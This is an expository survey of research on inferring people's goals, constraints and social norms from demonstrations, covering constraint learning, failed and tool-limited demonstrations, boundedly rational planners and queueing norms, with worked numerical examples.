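A learner may not need the full reward to predict behaviour somewhere new. In a grid with wind that the agents couldn't control, Rolland and colleagues found that demonstrations from four agents, each facing a different wind pattern, were enough to find the best policy under other patterns. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, full identification required the equations to have a rank of 799, but their rank was 552. Demonstrations from two firms facing different levels of economic uncertainty were still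 enough to predict behaviour when uncertainty was much higher. When the learner also knew the three features that made up the firm's reward, it could recover the reward exactly.

These results hold only if the learner has an at least approximately correct model of what each person's actions do. A learner that assumed everyone had a car would solve the wrong equations. The theory also assumes that everyone has the same actions and sometimes takes each of them. To include a commuter without a car, a modeller would have to assume that this person occasionally tries to drive and stays in the same place, but real commuters without cars don't try to drive.

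### Mixing safe behaviour

Lindner and colleagues study the opposite case, in which people share constraints but have different, unknown rewards. Their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), learns the constraints without inferring anyone's rewards. They assume only that every demonstrator obeys the constraints and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features.

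CoCoRL represents each demonstrator by their expected discounted total of each feature. It then forms the convex hull of these points, which contains every weighted average of them. To see why everything in the hull is safe, suppose that one policy has an expected cost of C₁, another has a cost of C₂, and neither exceeds the limit ε. A mixture that gives the first policy a weight of m has a cost of

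m × C₁ + (1 − m) × C₂ ≤ ε

The same holds for any number of policies and limits. Each flat side of the hull gives a limit on the features, so a standard CMDP solver can find the best policy in the hull for any new reward.

Suppose that several perfectly rational commuters all have parking permits that cover at most 10% of their trips. The learner doesn't know about the permits. Depending on their tastes, each commuter will do one of four things:

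- always take the bus
- always walk
- drive on 10% of trips and take the bus on the rest
- drive on 10% of trips and walk on the rest

These are the four corners of the true safe set. If the demonstrations include every pattern except "always take the bus", the learner's hull contains no policy with more than 90% bus trips. Someone who likes buses best would have to drive on the other 10%, which is within the permit but not what they want. Adding a demonstration from a commuter who always takes the bus makes the hull match the true safe set exactly.

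Lindner and colleagues' proof of convergence follows the same reasoning. If the demonstrators' rewards and the new reward are all weighted sums of the features, drawn from the same distribution, the demonstrations will eventually include every corner that matters. The chance that the learner misses the best safe policy then approaches zero. They prove this for noisily rational demonstrators too. But with ten limits and ten features, there can be on the order of 100,000 corners.

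They also prove that no larger set would be guaranteed safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some constraints would forbid it and still be consistent with all the demonstrations. CoCoRL therefore excludes behavior that nobody demonstrates, whatever the reason. For example, it would exclude driving if no villager drove, even if the only reason was that they all hated it.

On 10-by-10 grids, CoCoRL consistently found safe policies, and with more demonstrations it approached the best safe reward. This remained true when the goals moved and when the agent's moves were no longer partly random. Lindner and colleagues compared it with an idealised imitator that stored every demonstrator's policy and used whichever was best for the new goal. The imitator did exactly as well as CoCoRL until the effects of actions changed, when it became unsafe because it repeated the old actions. CoCoRL kept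 the limits on where the agent could spend its time and planned again.

In the driving simulator, every policy that CoCoRL found in the hull was safe. But with few demonstrations, it sometimes found no policy and defaulted to stopping before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward. It needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. The imitator did better on the original task, partly because it copied the demonstrators perfectly. It did much worse when the task changed from turning to driving straight on, and it became unsafe when the other drivers became more aggressive.

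All of this assumes that the commuters share the same constraints. If one commuter in the pool had unlimited parking and drove every day, the hull would include driving every day, which the permit holders can't do.

### Why one task forbids too much

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023, *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*) also assume shared constraints, but they give the learner the reward for each task. They criticise CoCoRL for making the learner replay what demonstrators have already done, which could work very badly on a new task. The grid results partly support this criticism, since CoCoRL did no better there than picking the best demonstrator. But in the driving simulator, CoCoRL was able to drive straight after seeing only demonstrations of turns.

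Their method, like the one Hugessen and colleagues start from, is a game in which one player trains policies under the current constraint and the other chooses the constraint.

With only one task, the constraint side of the game can easily forbid too much. Agents in training usually get a bonus for varying their behaviour, so they sometimes visit every place they can reach. The constraint side then improves its score by forbidding any place that the agent visits and the demonstrator doesn't, including harmless places that were never on the demonstrator's way. For example, a learner trained only on trips to work might forbid the road to the hospital.

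Using demonstrations from several tasks corrects this. Kim and colleagues train one policy for each task but a single constraint for all of them, and allow only constraints that every demonstrator satisfies. Trips to the hospital show that its road is open, but a road that nobody takes still looks forbidden if it would shorten many journeys. Lindner and colleagues prove that one fixed penalty may not work for two tasks, but Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the penalty weight differ between tasks.

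Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, which they divided into 100 squares. The learner received demonstrations for ten goals, one in each square of the right-hand column. The robot could walk through walls but received a penalty for doing so. Walls filled 36 of the squares. All the methods below found all 36, but they differed in how many open squares they also marked as wall.

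| How the constraint was learned | Open squares marked as wall | Goals marked as wall |
|---|---|---|
| From one task | 15 | 7 of 10 |
| Average of ten constraints, each from one task | 16 | 6 of 10 |
| Highest value from the ten constraints | 33 | 10 of 10 |
| From all ten tasks together | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Learning a constraint from each task separately and combining them afterwards didn't help, because each constraint already forbade places that its demonstrator had no reason to visit. Training on all the tasks together prevented those mistakes. But the training demonstrations covered every possible goal, so the maze experiment doesn't show how many tasks a learner needs to train on before it can handle a new one.

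In Kim and colleagues' theoretical analysis, identifying a constraint exactly requires as many demonstrators as there are state–action pairs. All of them would have to be at the limit of what the constraint allows, and none could behave like a mixture of the others. A grid of 100 squares with four moves would need 400 such demonstrators. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They prove instead that with enough tasks, drawn from the same distribution as future ones, the learner will do about as well as the demonstrators in both reward and safety. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of their length. The guarantee is an average over tasks, so the learner could still do badly on an unusual one.

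Limiting what the constraint could depend on also made it easier to find. In two experiments with a single task, the robot had to stay below a speed limit or on one side of a line. When the learner was restricted to constraints on speed alone or position alone, it recovered the true constraint. With noisy demonstrators, it did not recover the constraint exactly, but its policies earned more reward than the demonstrators' and were just as safe.

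### Demonstrators with different bodies

People and robots may differ in their physical abilities as well as their circumstances. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, study a robot that learns from other robots, some of which can make movements that it can't. Their method gives each demonstration two scores between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

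- **Feasibility** measures whether the learner could follow the demonstrated path. A neural network chooses the action most likely to reach each successive state, and a simulator shows where the learner would end up. The further it strays from the demonstration, the lower the score.
- **Optimality** measures how close the demonstration's return comes to the best return of any feasible demonstration that starts nearby.

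The learner then imitates high-scoring demonstrations more often. Scores are comparable only between demonstrations with similar starting points, because a car that starts far from its destination will score lower than one that starts close by, even if both drive perfectly.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to lower an object to a table without hitting an obstacle. The demonstrations came from an arm with seven working joints and from the same arm with only three, which limited it to a single plane. The learner also had three working joints. Only 1% of its 1,000 demonstrations were good ones from the three-jointed arm. The rest were split evenly between poor ones from that arm and good ones from the seven-jointed arm, many of which the learner couldn't follow. In simulation and on a real arm, the learner earned more reward with both scores than with either score alone or with earlier imitation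 methods. Cao and Sadigh also found an advantage in four other simulated tasks.

The feasibility score keeps the learner from copying demonstrations it can't follow, but it doesn't detect options the demonstrator lacked. A seven-jointed arm learning from three-jointed ones could follow every demonstration, so all of them would be feasible. It would imitate the best path in the plane and never find a shorter one around the side. The method must also be given each demonstration's return, so it doesn't have to infer what the demonstrator wanted.

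### Sorting demonstrations into types

Demonstrations often come without labels showing who produced them. In *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues consider traffic data that doesn't label vehicles as cars or trucks. Trucks need to keep a longer distance from the vehicle in front, so a single constraint learned from both could be dangerous for trucks.

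Qiao and colleagues' method repeats three steps. It first sorts the trajectories into types according to how often each type visits particular states and takes particular actions. It then learns a constraint for each type, much as Anwar and colleagues do for a single demonstrator. Finally, it trains a policy for each type, encouraging the policies to stay distinct, and compares them with the demonstrations. The method sorts whole trajectories instead of single steps because cars and trucks behave alike much of the time. On grids and simulated robots, they report better constraints and control than earlier methods.

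They assume that all types have the same reward, so any difference between types must come from their constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes instead that types share their constraints and differ only in their preferences. Its method, MOCI, estimates the probability that each trajectory belongs to each type, then uses those probabilities to refit every type's reward weights. It also adds shared constraints one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry do, and repeats the whole process.

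In MOCI's main test, ten simulated walkers preferred grass, ten preferred rocks and none could cross water. MOCI recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that nobody had visited. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of demonstrator.

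Most of that improvement seems to have come from something other than separating the walkers. When MOCI treated all 20 as one type, its average error over 50 runs was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 with two types. That difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. MOCI also requires the number of types to be set in advance.

The two methods would explain the pooled commuters' choices differently. Suppose each correctly separated the people with cars from those without, and speed was the only reward feature. Given w = 1, Qiao and colleagues' method would correctly infer that one group couldn't drive. MOCI couldn't rule out the car for anyone, because some people drove, so it would infer w = 1 for one group and −0.41 for the other. If the people who never drove owned cars but disliked using them, Qiao and colleagues' method would instead wrongly infer that they couldn't drive.

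## What do failed and limited attempts reveal about a person's goals?

The commuter without a car never tries to drive, but people do attempt things they turn out to be unable to do. A failed attempt gives evidence about a person's goals that a missing option doesn't. *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) tested whether 18-month-old children can use that evidence.

Meltzoff built five toys that the children couldn't have seen before, including a dumbbell that came apart if someone pulled hard, a box with a button to press with a stick, and a prong with a loop to hang on it. He divided 40 children into four groups of ten. In three of the groups, an adult handled each toy three times in front of the child. Every child then had 20 seconds with each toy, and Meltzoff counted how often the children performed the target act, such as pulling the dumbbell apart.

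| What the adult did first | Average number of target acts, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Performed the target act | 3.80 |
| Tried to perform it and failed every time | 4.00 |
| Handled the toy without trying | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 1.20 |

In the failed attempts, the adult's hand slipped off the dumbbell, the stick missed the button, or the loop fell beside the prong. The adult gave no sign of failure in words or facial expressions. Children who saw only failures did as well as those who saw successes. Eight of the ten children in each of these two groups performed the target act with the first toy, so the children who saw failures didn't need to watch a series of them to understand what the adult was trying to do.

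The children did more than reproduce results. In one of the failed attempts, the loop ended up on the table below the prong. Another group saw the adult drop the loop in the same place while handling it without trying to hang it up. Nine out of ten children hung the loop on the prong after seeing the failed attempts, compared with two out of ten after seeing the handling. Nine of the ten children in the handling group copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements, so they imitated the adult when nothing suggested another goal.

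In a second experiment, another 60 children watched either a person or a mechanical device try to pull the dumbbell apart. The device's pincers slipped off just as the person's fingers did. Of the children who had watched the person, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* notes that some psychologists have questioned whether Meltzoff's task measures an understanding of intentions or of desires, but either would help a child work out the adult's goal.

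### Why outcomes are misleading

Suppose a learner observes only whether the dumbbell ends up in one piece, and assumes that an adult who wants to pull it apart succeeds 90% of the time. Three failures in a row would then have a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. An adult who wants the dumbbell whole would leave it whole every time, so the learner favours the wrong goal by 1,000 to 1.

If the learner knows that the adult's grip fails nine times out of ten, the probability of three failures rises to 0.9³ = 0.73. The learner no longer draws the false conclusion, but the outcomes are now almost useless as evidence for either goal, so it has to infer the true goal from the movement. If a hard outward pull is 18 times as likely from someone who wants the dumbbell apart, a single failed pull favours that goal by about 16 to 1 (18 × 0.9).

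### Failures with labels

Some robotics researchers tell the learner which demonstrations failed. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, treat a failed demonstration as an example of what not to do. They start with a bell curve over the robot's velocity at each point, centred on what the demonstrators did. They then replace each bell curve with a doughnut-shaped distribution, which is low in the middle and higher around it, so the robot tries movements close to the demonstrated ones without repeating them.

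Failed human attempts help a robot search for a solution, but they don't reveal the goal. IEEE Spectrum's *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures* explains that the robot keeps trying different things until it achieves its objective, and the human failures indicate how far it should stray. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) adds that someone must sort the failures by hand into those that overshoot the goal and those that fall short.

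Failed demonstrations are still better than none. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard taught a robot to play ping pong from people's failed attempts. It learned faster this way than from a random strategy, especially when it had more dimensions to search.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) presents a method that learns from both successful demonstrations and labelled failures. It matches the average feature counts of the successes, as in ordinary maximum entropy IRL, and also favours policies whose feature counts are far from those of the failures. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that training emphasises the successes first and gives the failures more influence later. In simulations and on a real robot, the method learned faster and generalised better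 than IRL from successes alone, particularly when there were few successes.

A label shows that an attempt failed, but not which part of it was wrong. A learner that had only one failed attempt at the dumbbell, and avoided all its features, would avoid the outward pull as well as the slip. Adding a successful demonstration helps because it also contains the pull.

In the more recent *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) train a network to measure how much an agent's behaviour differs from past failures. They use this difference as an extra reward in tasks where the ordinary reward is rare, and report results competitive with existing methods.

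### Failures from planning too little

Most failures in everyday life aren't labeled as failures, and many happen because people don't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies a puzzle in which an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that wants a gem behind two doors may use its only key on the first door and get stuck at the second.

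A noisily rational learner tends to misread this mistake because it assumes that the agent has planned the whole route. Suppose an agent that plans this way would open the first door 1% of the time if it wanted the locked gem and 10% of the time if it wanted another. Opening the door then favours the other gem by 10 to 1. But suppose one agent in three is short-sighted, and short-sighted agents who want the locked gem open the door 90% of the time. The probability that an agent who wants the locked gem opens the door rises to about 31%, so the same action favours the locked gem by about 3 to 1.

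Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent that plans part of the route, follows that plan and then plans again. Each time, the agent draws a random limit on how many states it can examine. It tends to examine states that seem to lie on a cheap route:

P(examine a state) ∝ exp(−(cost so far + estimated distance to the goal) / noise)

The estimated distance ignores locked doors, so the agent may head straight for a gem it can't reach. The learner keeps several guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the learner extends the plans and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the movement.

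In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at several points along ten routes, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The learner's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a noisily rational learner. In a larger set of simulated gem puzzles, it ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases after a quarter of the route, compared with 44% for the noisily rational learner. After three-quarters of the route, the noisily rational learner was slightly ahead, at 80% to 74%, but it had unrealistic access to the routes beforehand.

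*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two other kinds of mistake. Agents can take an action they didn't plan, or temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one. In one task, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "pear" but first spells "paer". People correctly guessed "pear" from the misspelled stack. The noisily rational model rated "reap" more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

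People and the noisily rational model disagreed even more clearly in the gem puzzles. When an agent wasted a key on the first of two doors to the red gem, people became confident that it wanted the red gem, even though they knew it would never reach it. The model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

Across all the routes, Alanqary and colleagues' model correlated at 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people in the gem task and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the word task. They fitted the model's parameters to the same judgements, but most other parameter settings also did well. For simple slips, models without limited planning did slightly better. Their more elaborate model is most useful when one short-sighted decision affects everything that follows.

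Both studies give the learner a short list of possible goals and a correct description of the puzzle, including every locked door. A learner that didn't know about the second lock could repeat the commuter mistake. It would see the agent stop at a door that seemed open and might conclude that the agent no longer wanted the gem.

### When the tool limits the demonstrator

A demonstrator may plan well and make no mistakes but have a poor tool. With some joysticks, an operator can move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so a diagonal movement becomes a series of separate ones. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the operator does the best the joystick allows. In each state, the operator can take only some of the actions available to the robot, and the learner may not know which.

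A robot that imitates the operator's actions will copy the joystick's limits. IRL can do the same if it rewards actions, because it may infer that the operator dislikes diagonal movements. Li and colleagues avoid this by rewarding only states. Their method, LfCD-GRIP, works as follows:

1. **Closeness to the goal.** The last state in a demonstration gets a score of 1, and a state k steps earlier gets δ^k, where δ is slightly below 1. A neural network learns to predict these scores from the states.
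2. **Reward.** Each move earns the score of the new state minus the score of the old one.
3. **Confidence.** The network scores each state several times, with different parts of the network randomly switched off. The learner trusts a score if it varies less than the most variable score among the demonstrated states.
4. **Interpolation.** If the robot passes through unfamiliar states between two trusted ones, the learner fills in the scores along the way.

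An earlier method uses only closeness and reward. It also pushes scores towards zero for the states the robot explores, which discourages the robot from leaving the demonstrated route, whereas interpolation encourages it to leave.

For example, suppose δ = 0.95 and the robot leaves the demonstrated route 24 steps from the goal. It makes eight diagonal moves through unfamiliar squares and rejoins the route 8 steps from the goal. The trusted scores at the two ends of this shortcut are 0.95²⁴ = 0.29 and 0.95⁸ = 0.66. The learner spreads the 16 steps of progress evenly over the eight moves, so each diagonal move counts as two steps towards the goal, and the score halfway along the shortcut is 0.95¹⁶ = 0.44.

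Without discounting, the rewards for a whole route add up to the final score minus the starting score, however long the route is. The robot prefers the shortcut because discounting makes early progress worth more.

Early in training, the learner replaces most interpolated scores with zero, then gradually stops. When Li and colleagues omitted this precaution in one simulated task, the robot relied on bad scores and failed to learn the task.

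### How much faster was the robot?

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a grid where the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically. The demonstrator needed 32 steps, while the shortest route with diagonal moves took 24. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps from a single demonstration, and none of the other methods beat the demonstrator. But LfCD-GRIP's average rose to 33.5 steps when the closeness network had ten rounds of initial training instead of two.

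In a maze, a demonstrator limited to a tenth of the available acceleration took about 264 steps. The earlier closeness method took 113 and LfCD-GRIP took 103, so most of the improvement didn't depend on interpolation. LfCD-GRIP also did best when a simulated arm had to pick up or push objects, and its advantage in the pushing task grew as the demonstrator's limits tightened.

For a test on a real arm, operators gave 550 demonstrations in simulation, using a game controller that moved the arm along one axis at a time. The task was to grasp a cube, which started in one of three fixed positions, and lift it slightly. After training in simulation, the imitation policy took 100 seconds on the real arm and LfCD-GRIP took 12 seconds.

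Li and colleagues describe this as ten times faster, though it is closer to eight. Moving along three axes at once can make it at most three times faster if each axis moves at the same speed as before. The rest must have come from something else, such as larger movements or fewer pauses.

### Is the shortcut forbidden?

The grid has a shorter route that the demonstrator never takes, and the demonstration fits two explanations. Chou and colleagues' method for learning constraints would infer that every shorter route crosses a forbidden square. Li and colleagues' method instead attributes the longer route to the demonstrator's controls and takes the shortcut.

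Suppose an operator steers a robot around a rug in the middle of a room to keep the rug clean. The learner would calculate the same closeness scores if the joystick had forced that route. In either case, it would fill in scores for the rug and send the robot across it.

Speed limits raise the same problem. In the maze, every action the trained agent took was outside the demonstrator's range. Li and colleagues chose such limits to represent demonstrations that people perform slowly for safety and reliability. The agent was right to ignore the limit if it was needed only during the demonstration, but all of those actions would be violations if the limit also protected people near the robot.

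A learner that knew the joystick's limits could compare the demonstrator's route with the other routes the joystick allowed. On an open grid without diagonal moves, all routes that go only right and down are equally long, so following the edge takes no extra steps and reveals little about how the demonstrator values the middle. But if the demonstrator took 40 steps when the joystick allowed 32, something other than the joystick, such as the rug, would have to explain the extra eight. LfCD-GRIP doesn't make this comparison because it is designed to work even when the limits are unknown.

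The method also needs the demonstrator to reach the goal, because it gives the final state the highest score. If it learned from Meltzoff's failed attempts, it would reward a robot for dropping the loop on the table. It could also reward the wrong state if an operator with a motor impairment sent a command they didn't intend and the recording ended there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for tasks without a clear goal state.

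### Demonstrations that stop early

Demonstrators sometimes stop before the goal because continuing would be unsafe, physically difficult or repetitive. Someone teaching a robot to drive a screw, for instance, might show only the first few turns. *Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can continue the task from where the demonstration stops.

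The method separates free movement from movement in contact with an object, then divides the contact part wherever the direction of motion changes. It describes each piece as a rotation around a line combined with movement along that line. A straight push is the case with no rotation. If one turn drives a screw forward by 1 millimetre, ten turns drive it forward by 10, so the robot can extend the motion beyond the point where the person stopped. The robot uses the demonstrated end point to set its initial speed, but not to decide when to stop. Force measurements help it correct its position and adjust its speed.

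Hu and colleagues tested the method on inserting pegs and batteries, opening locks and driving screws. They report that it succeeded more often than other methods that learn from one demonstration.

The demonstration must include at least part of every stage that involves contact. If a person inserts a key but never begins to turn it, the robot has no turning motion to continue. The method also can't distinguish an unfinished action from a small, complete one. Someone who tightens a screw by half a turn to adjust a hinge produces the same motion as someone who stops early, so someone must tell the robot whether the demonstrator had finished.

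## When is obeying a social norm mistaken for wanting to?

A customer who waits ten minutes at a deli could walk straight to the counter. They stay in line because of a social norm, a rule that members of a group expect each other to follow. Unlike an incapacity, a norm leaves the act possible. Breaking it has consequences such as complaints, embarrassment or guilt, which people will accept if they gain enough. They may also comply less when nobody is watching.

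Suppose the customer dislikes waiting by 0.2 units per minute, so a ten-minute wait has a utility of −2. Pushing in takes no time but has a utility of −5, of which −4 comes from other people's disapproval and −1 from conscience. A noisily rational customer then waits their turn 95.3% of the time. A learner whose model omits the queueing norm and includes only waiting time infers from these choices that the customer enjoys waiting by 0.3 units per minute.

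An assistant with this estimate would send the customer to the deli with the longest queue. The table compares the customer with someone who enjoys waiting, and with someone who dislikes it as much as the customer does but can't push in because of a barrier. In the third column, a fault in an online queue lets people skip ahead unseen. In the fourth, an emergency makes waiting 20 units worse.

| Why the person waits | Waits in an ordinary queue | Waits if nobody would notice | Waits in an emergency | Picks a 2-minute queue over a 10-minute one |
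|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys waiting | 95.3% | 95.3% | Almost never | 8% |
| Follows the norm | 95.3% | 26.9% | Almost never | 83% |
| Can't get past a barrier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Behaviour in the ordinary queue shows only that the penalty for pushing in is 3 units larger than the disutility of waiting. The penalty could be 5 and the disutility 2, or there could be no penalty and the person could value waiting at 3. The choice between two queues helps because the norm doesn't favour either of them.

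### Norms as logical rules

Writing norms as separate rules can keep them out of the reward. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) infer rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A queueing rule might be "always, if someone is ahead of you, don't order until they have been served".

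Earlier researchers had extracted such rules from records of running software. Kasenberg and Scheutz apply the idea to agents whose actions have partly random results, and score each candidate rule by its violation cost, which measures how far the behaviour breaks it. They build on a method that optimizes several objectives at once using genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. Violation cost alone would be a poor guide, because nobody can break a rule such as "always either order or don't order".

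Logicians disagree about whether this language suits norms. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argues that linear temporal logic, a common version, might not suit real-life norms. *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (2016) replies that the argument works only against one translation, in which "obligatory" means "always true" and "permitted" means "eventually true". The 2016 paper shows that the logic can specify exactly which sequences of events comply with the norms in the disputed example.

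A learner can mistake behaviour that everyone shares for obedience to a norm. Customers at a deli always breathe, for example, but no norm requires it. A formula can state what a norm demands, but everyone's behaviour can fit that formula without anyone following a norm.

### Weighing a desire against a shared rule

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) have the learner also assume that everyone may be following the same rules while pursuing their own desires. If many people act against their own interests in the same way, a shared rule is a likely reason.

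Each agent in their model has its own reward, minus an expected cost for breaking norms:

own reward − sum over norms of (probability that the norm is in force × cost of breaking it × 1 if the act breaks it, 0 if not)

To learn a norm ν, the learner asks how likely each observed action would be if ν were in force:

P(action | ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(state, action))

This is the noisily rational formula with Q^ν as the reward, where Q^ν is the action's expected return given the norm ν. The learner uses the formula to update its belief in ν.

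Suppose a visitor to the deli knows that customers dislike waiting, and gives a 5% probability to a rule against pushing in. A customer would wait 11.9% of the time without the rule and 95.3% of the time with it. Each customer who waits multiplies the odds of the rule by 8, so after three of them the visitor gives it a 96% probability. One customer who pushes in divides the odds by about 19, but the rule remains possible, whereas a single violation would rule it out in Scobee and Sastry's method.

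The visitor's task is harder if some customers, say one in ten, might enjoy waiting. Seeing one customer wait now favours the rule by only 4.7 to 1, but seeing ten in a row wait favours it by over five million to one, because ten customers in a row are very unlikely to all have that taste. This calculation assumes that customers' tastes are independent. If the whole town enjoys a chat in the queue, the tenth customer adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

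Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their learner in a simulated world where agents gather apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and judged 68 candidate norms, accepting any whose probability reached 95%. The results are averages over 13 runs.

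| Share of the 300 steps observed | Real norms that the newcomer accepted | Accepted norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

Earlier methods that learn norms by trial and error needed millions of steps. But by the end, the newcomer had accepted roughly 13 norms, only about four of them real. When the others followed just one norm, only 6% of the accepted norms were real.

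Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones, because the newcomer judged each candidate separately. Others applied to situations that never arose. For example, the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so nobody had moved under those conditions.

The newcomer also missed a real norm because it was hard to obey. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, which meant running after the cleaner to deliver them. They often failed, and after 300 steps the newcomer's average confidence in the norm was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that better learners should distinguish between an inability to follow a norm and the absence of one.

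The newcomer's likelihoods depended on knowing that the others wanted apples. The experiment therefore tests whether a learner can infer rules when it already knows what others want. It does not show how well the learner would distinguish rules from desires if it knew neither.

### Norms that depend on the relationship

Many norms apply only between certain people. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, consider two people who buy food and eat from the same dishes. Standard inverse planning would attribute this to their taste in food. Human observers would also infer that the two are close, because colleagues would feel awkward doing the same.

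Chen and colleagues treat the pair as a single agent and add a social cost to the usual physical one:

cost = effort + discomfort, where discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk measures how much an act exposes the two people to each other, regardless of their relationship. Intimacy ranges from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly the discomfort falls as intimacy increases.

Suppose a pair can either share a burrito bite by bite or leave without eating. Sharing has a risk of 4, γ is 1, and the burrito is worth 3 to a pair that wants it and 0 to one that doesn't. For a couple with intimacy 0.9, the discomfort is 0.4, and leaving favours "they didn't want it" by about 9 to 1. For colleagues with intimacy 0.2, the discomfort is 3.2, and the ratio is less than 2 to 1. A model that ignores discomfort would treat the two departures alike and underestimate how much the colleagues wanted the burrito.

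In six preregistered experiments, 1,554 participants read everyday stories and inferred what a pair wanted, what their relationship was or how much effort an action took. A language model proposed other things the pair could have done and scored each option for effort, risk and how well it met the goal. The inverse planning model then used these scores to make the same inferences. Chen and colleagues report that it captured people's judgements on all three questions. They also compared it with a version that left out discomfort and a version that included only discomfort.

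Using a language model to supply the options brings back the problem of assuming which options the pair had. Chen and colleagues point out that if the pair had run out of money, sharing one burrito may have been the best way for both to eat, and would reveal less about how close they are.

### Trading rules against goals

A person who knows a norm still has to decide whether to follow it. Glazier and colleagues infer penalties from demonstrations and also model this decision. They score how attractive each action is to an agent that cares only about the goal, and to one that takes the penalties into account. They combine the two scores using multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of deliberation.

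In this model, the person attends to either the goal or the constraints at any moment, and two weights set how often they attend to each. An option gains support when it is better than the average of the others on whichever the person is attending to, and loses support when it is worse. Support builds up over time, similar options reduce each other's support, and the person picks the option with the most.

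The psychological model can reproduce choices that a weighted average can't. Suppose three roads score 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the goal, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the constraints. Whatever the weights, the middle road averages 1/3 and one of the others averages at least as much, yet people often prefer such a compromise. On 100 simulated grids, agents that used the psychological model reached the goal in fewer steps and broke fewer constraints than agents that used a weighted average.

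Glazier and colleagues had only planned experiments with people. *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) describes one that five of the team carried out with another colleague. They asked 185 people online to choose between roads at junctions. Each road had one score for how quickly it led to the destination and another for how safe it was. The 81 junctions, one for each square of a grid, received an average of 21 answers each. The researchers built 200 "human" routes by sampling from these answers and compared them with routes from the models.

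At every setting of the weights, the psychological model matched the human routes better than the weighted average did. It matched them best with a weight of 0.2 on the goal and 0.8 on the constraints. Loreggia and colleagues conclude that, on average, participants cared much more about driving safely than about arriving.

The 0.8 can't show whether participants were following a norm. Each road displayed its safety score, so someone who preferred safe roads would have given the same answers as someone who felt obliged to take them. No participant travelled a whole route, so the experiment also doesn't show how people behave after they have broken a rule or lost time.

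A related weakness is that the penalties depend on the original reward the designer specifies. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* leaves the case of an unknown reward to future work. At the deli, a designer who correctly says that ten minutes of waiting reduces the reward by 2 units would get a penalty of 5 for pushing in. A designer who assumes that people don't mind waiting would get a penalty of 3.

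### What evidence separates a norm from a preference?

The exceptions people allow can help distinguish a norm from a preference. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine et al., 2022) suggests that a deli customer who has dropped their spoon can probably go to the front of the line for a new one. So can someone who wants a glass of tap water, but someone who wants a soda probably can't, even if serving it would delay the line just as much. Neither a preference for waiting nor a fixed penalty for going to the front would produce this pattern, so a learner needs to know the rule's purpose as well as the penalty for breaking it.

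To find out when people accept exceptions to a norm, Awad and colleagues collected 301 people's judgements of 25 reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. They also asked how long the person cutting would delay the line, who would gain or lose, and what would happen if everyone were allowed to do the same. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) used similar scenarios, with 403 participants, to compare human judgements with those of the language models of the time. A language model that predicted such exceptions well could help a norm learner, since Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using language models to supply the learner's initial beliefs about which norms are likely.

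How people behave in private is also informative, as the online queue shows, but a learner may have trouble observing it, because people who know that a camera or an assistant is recording them are no longer acting in private.

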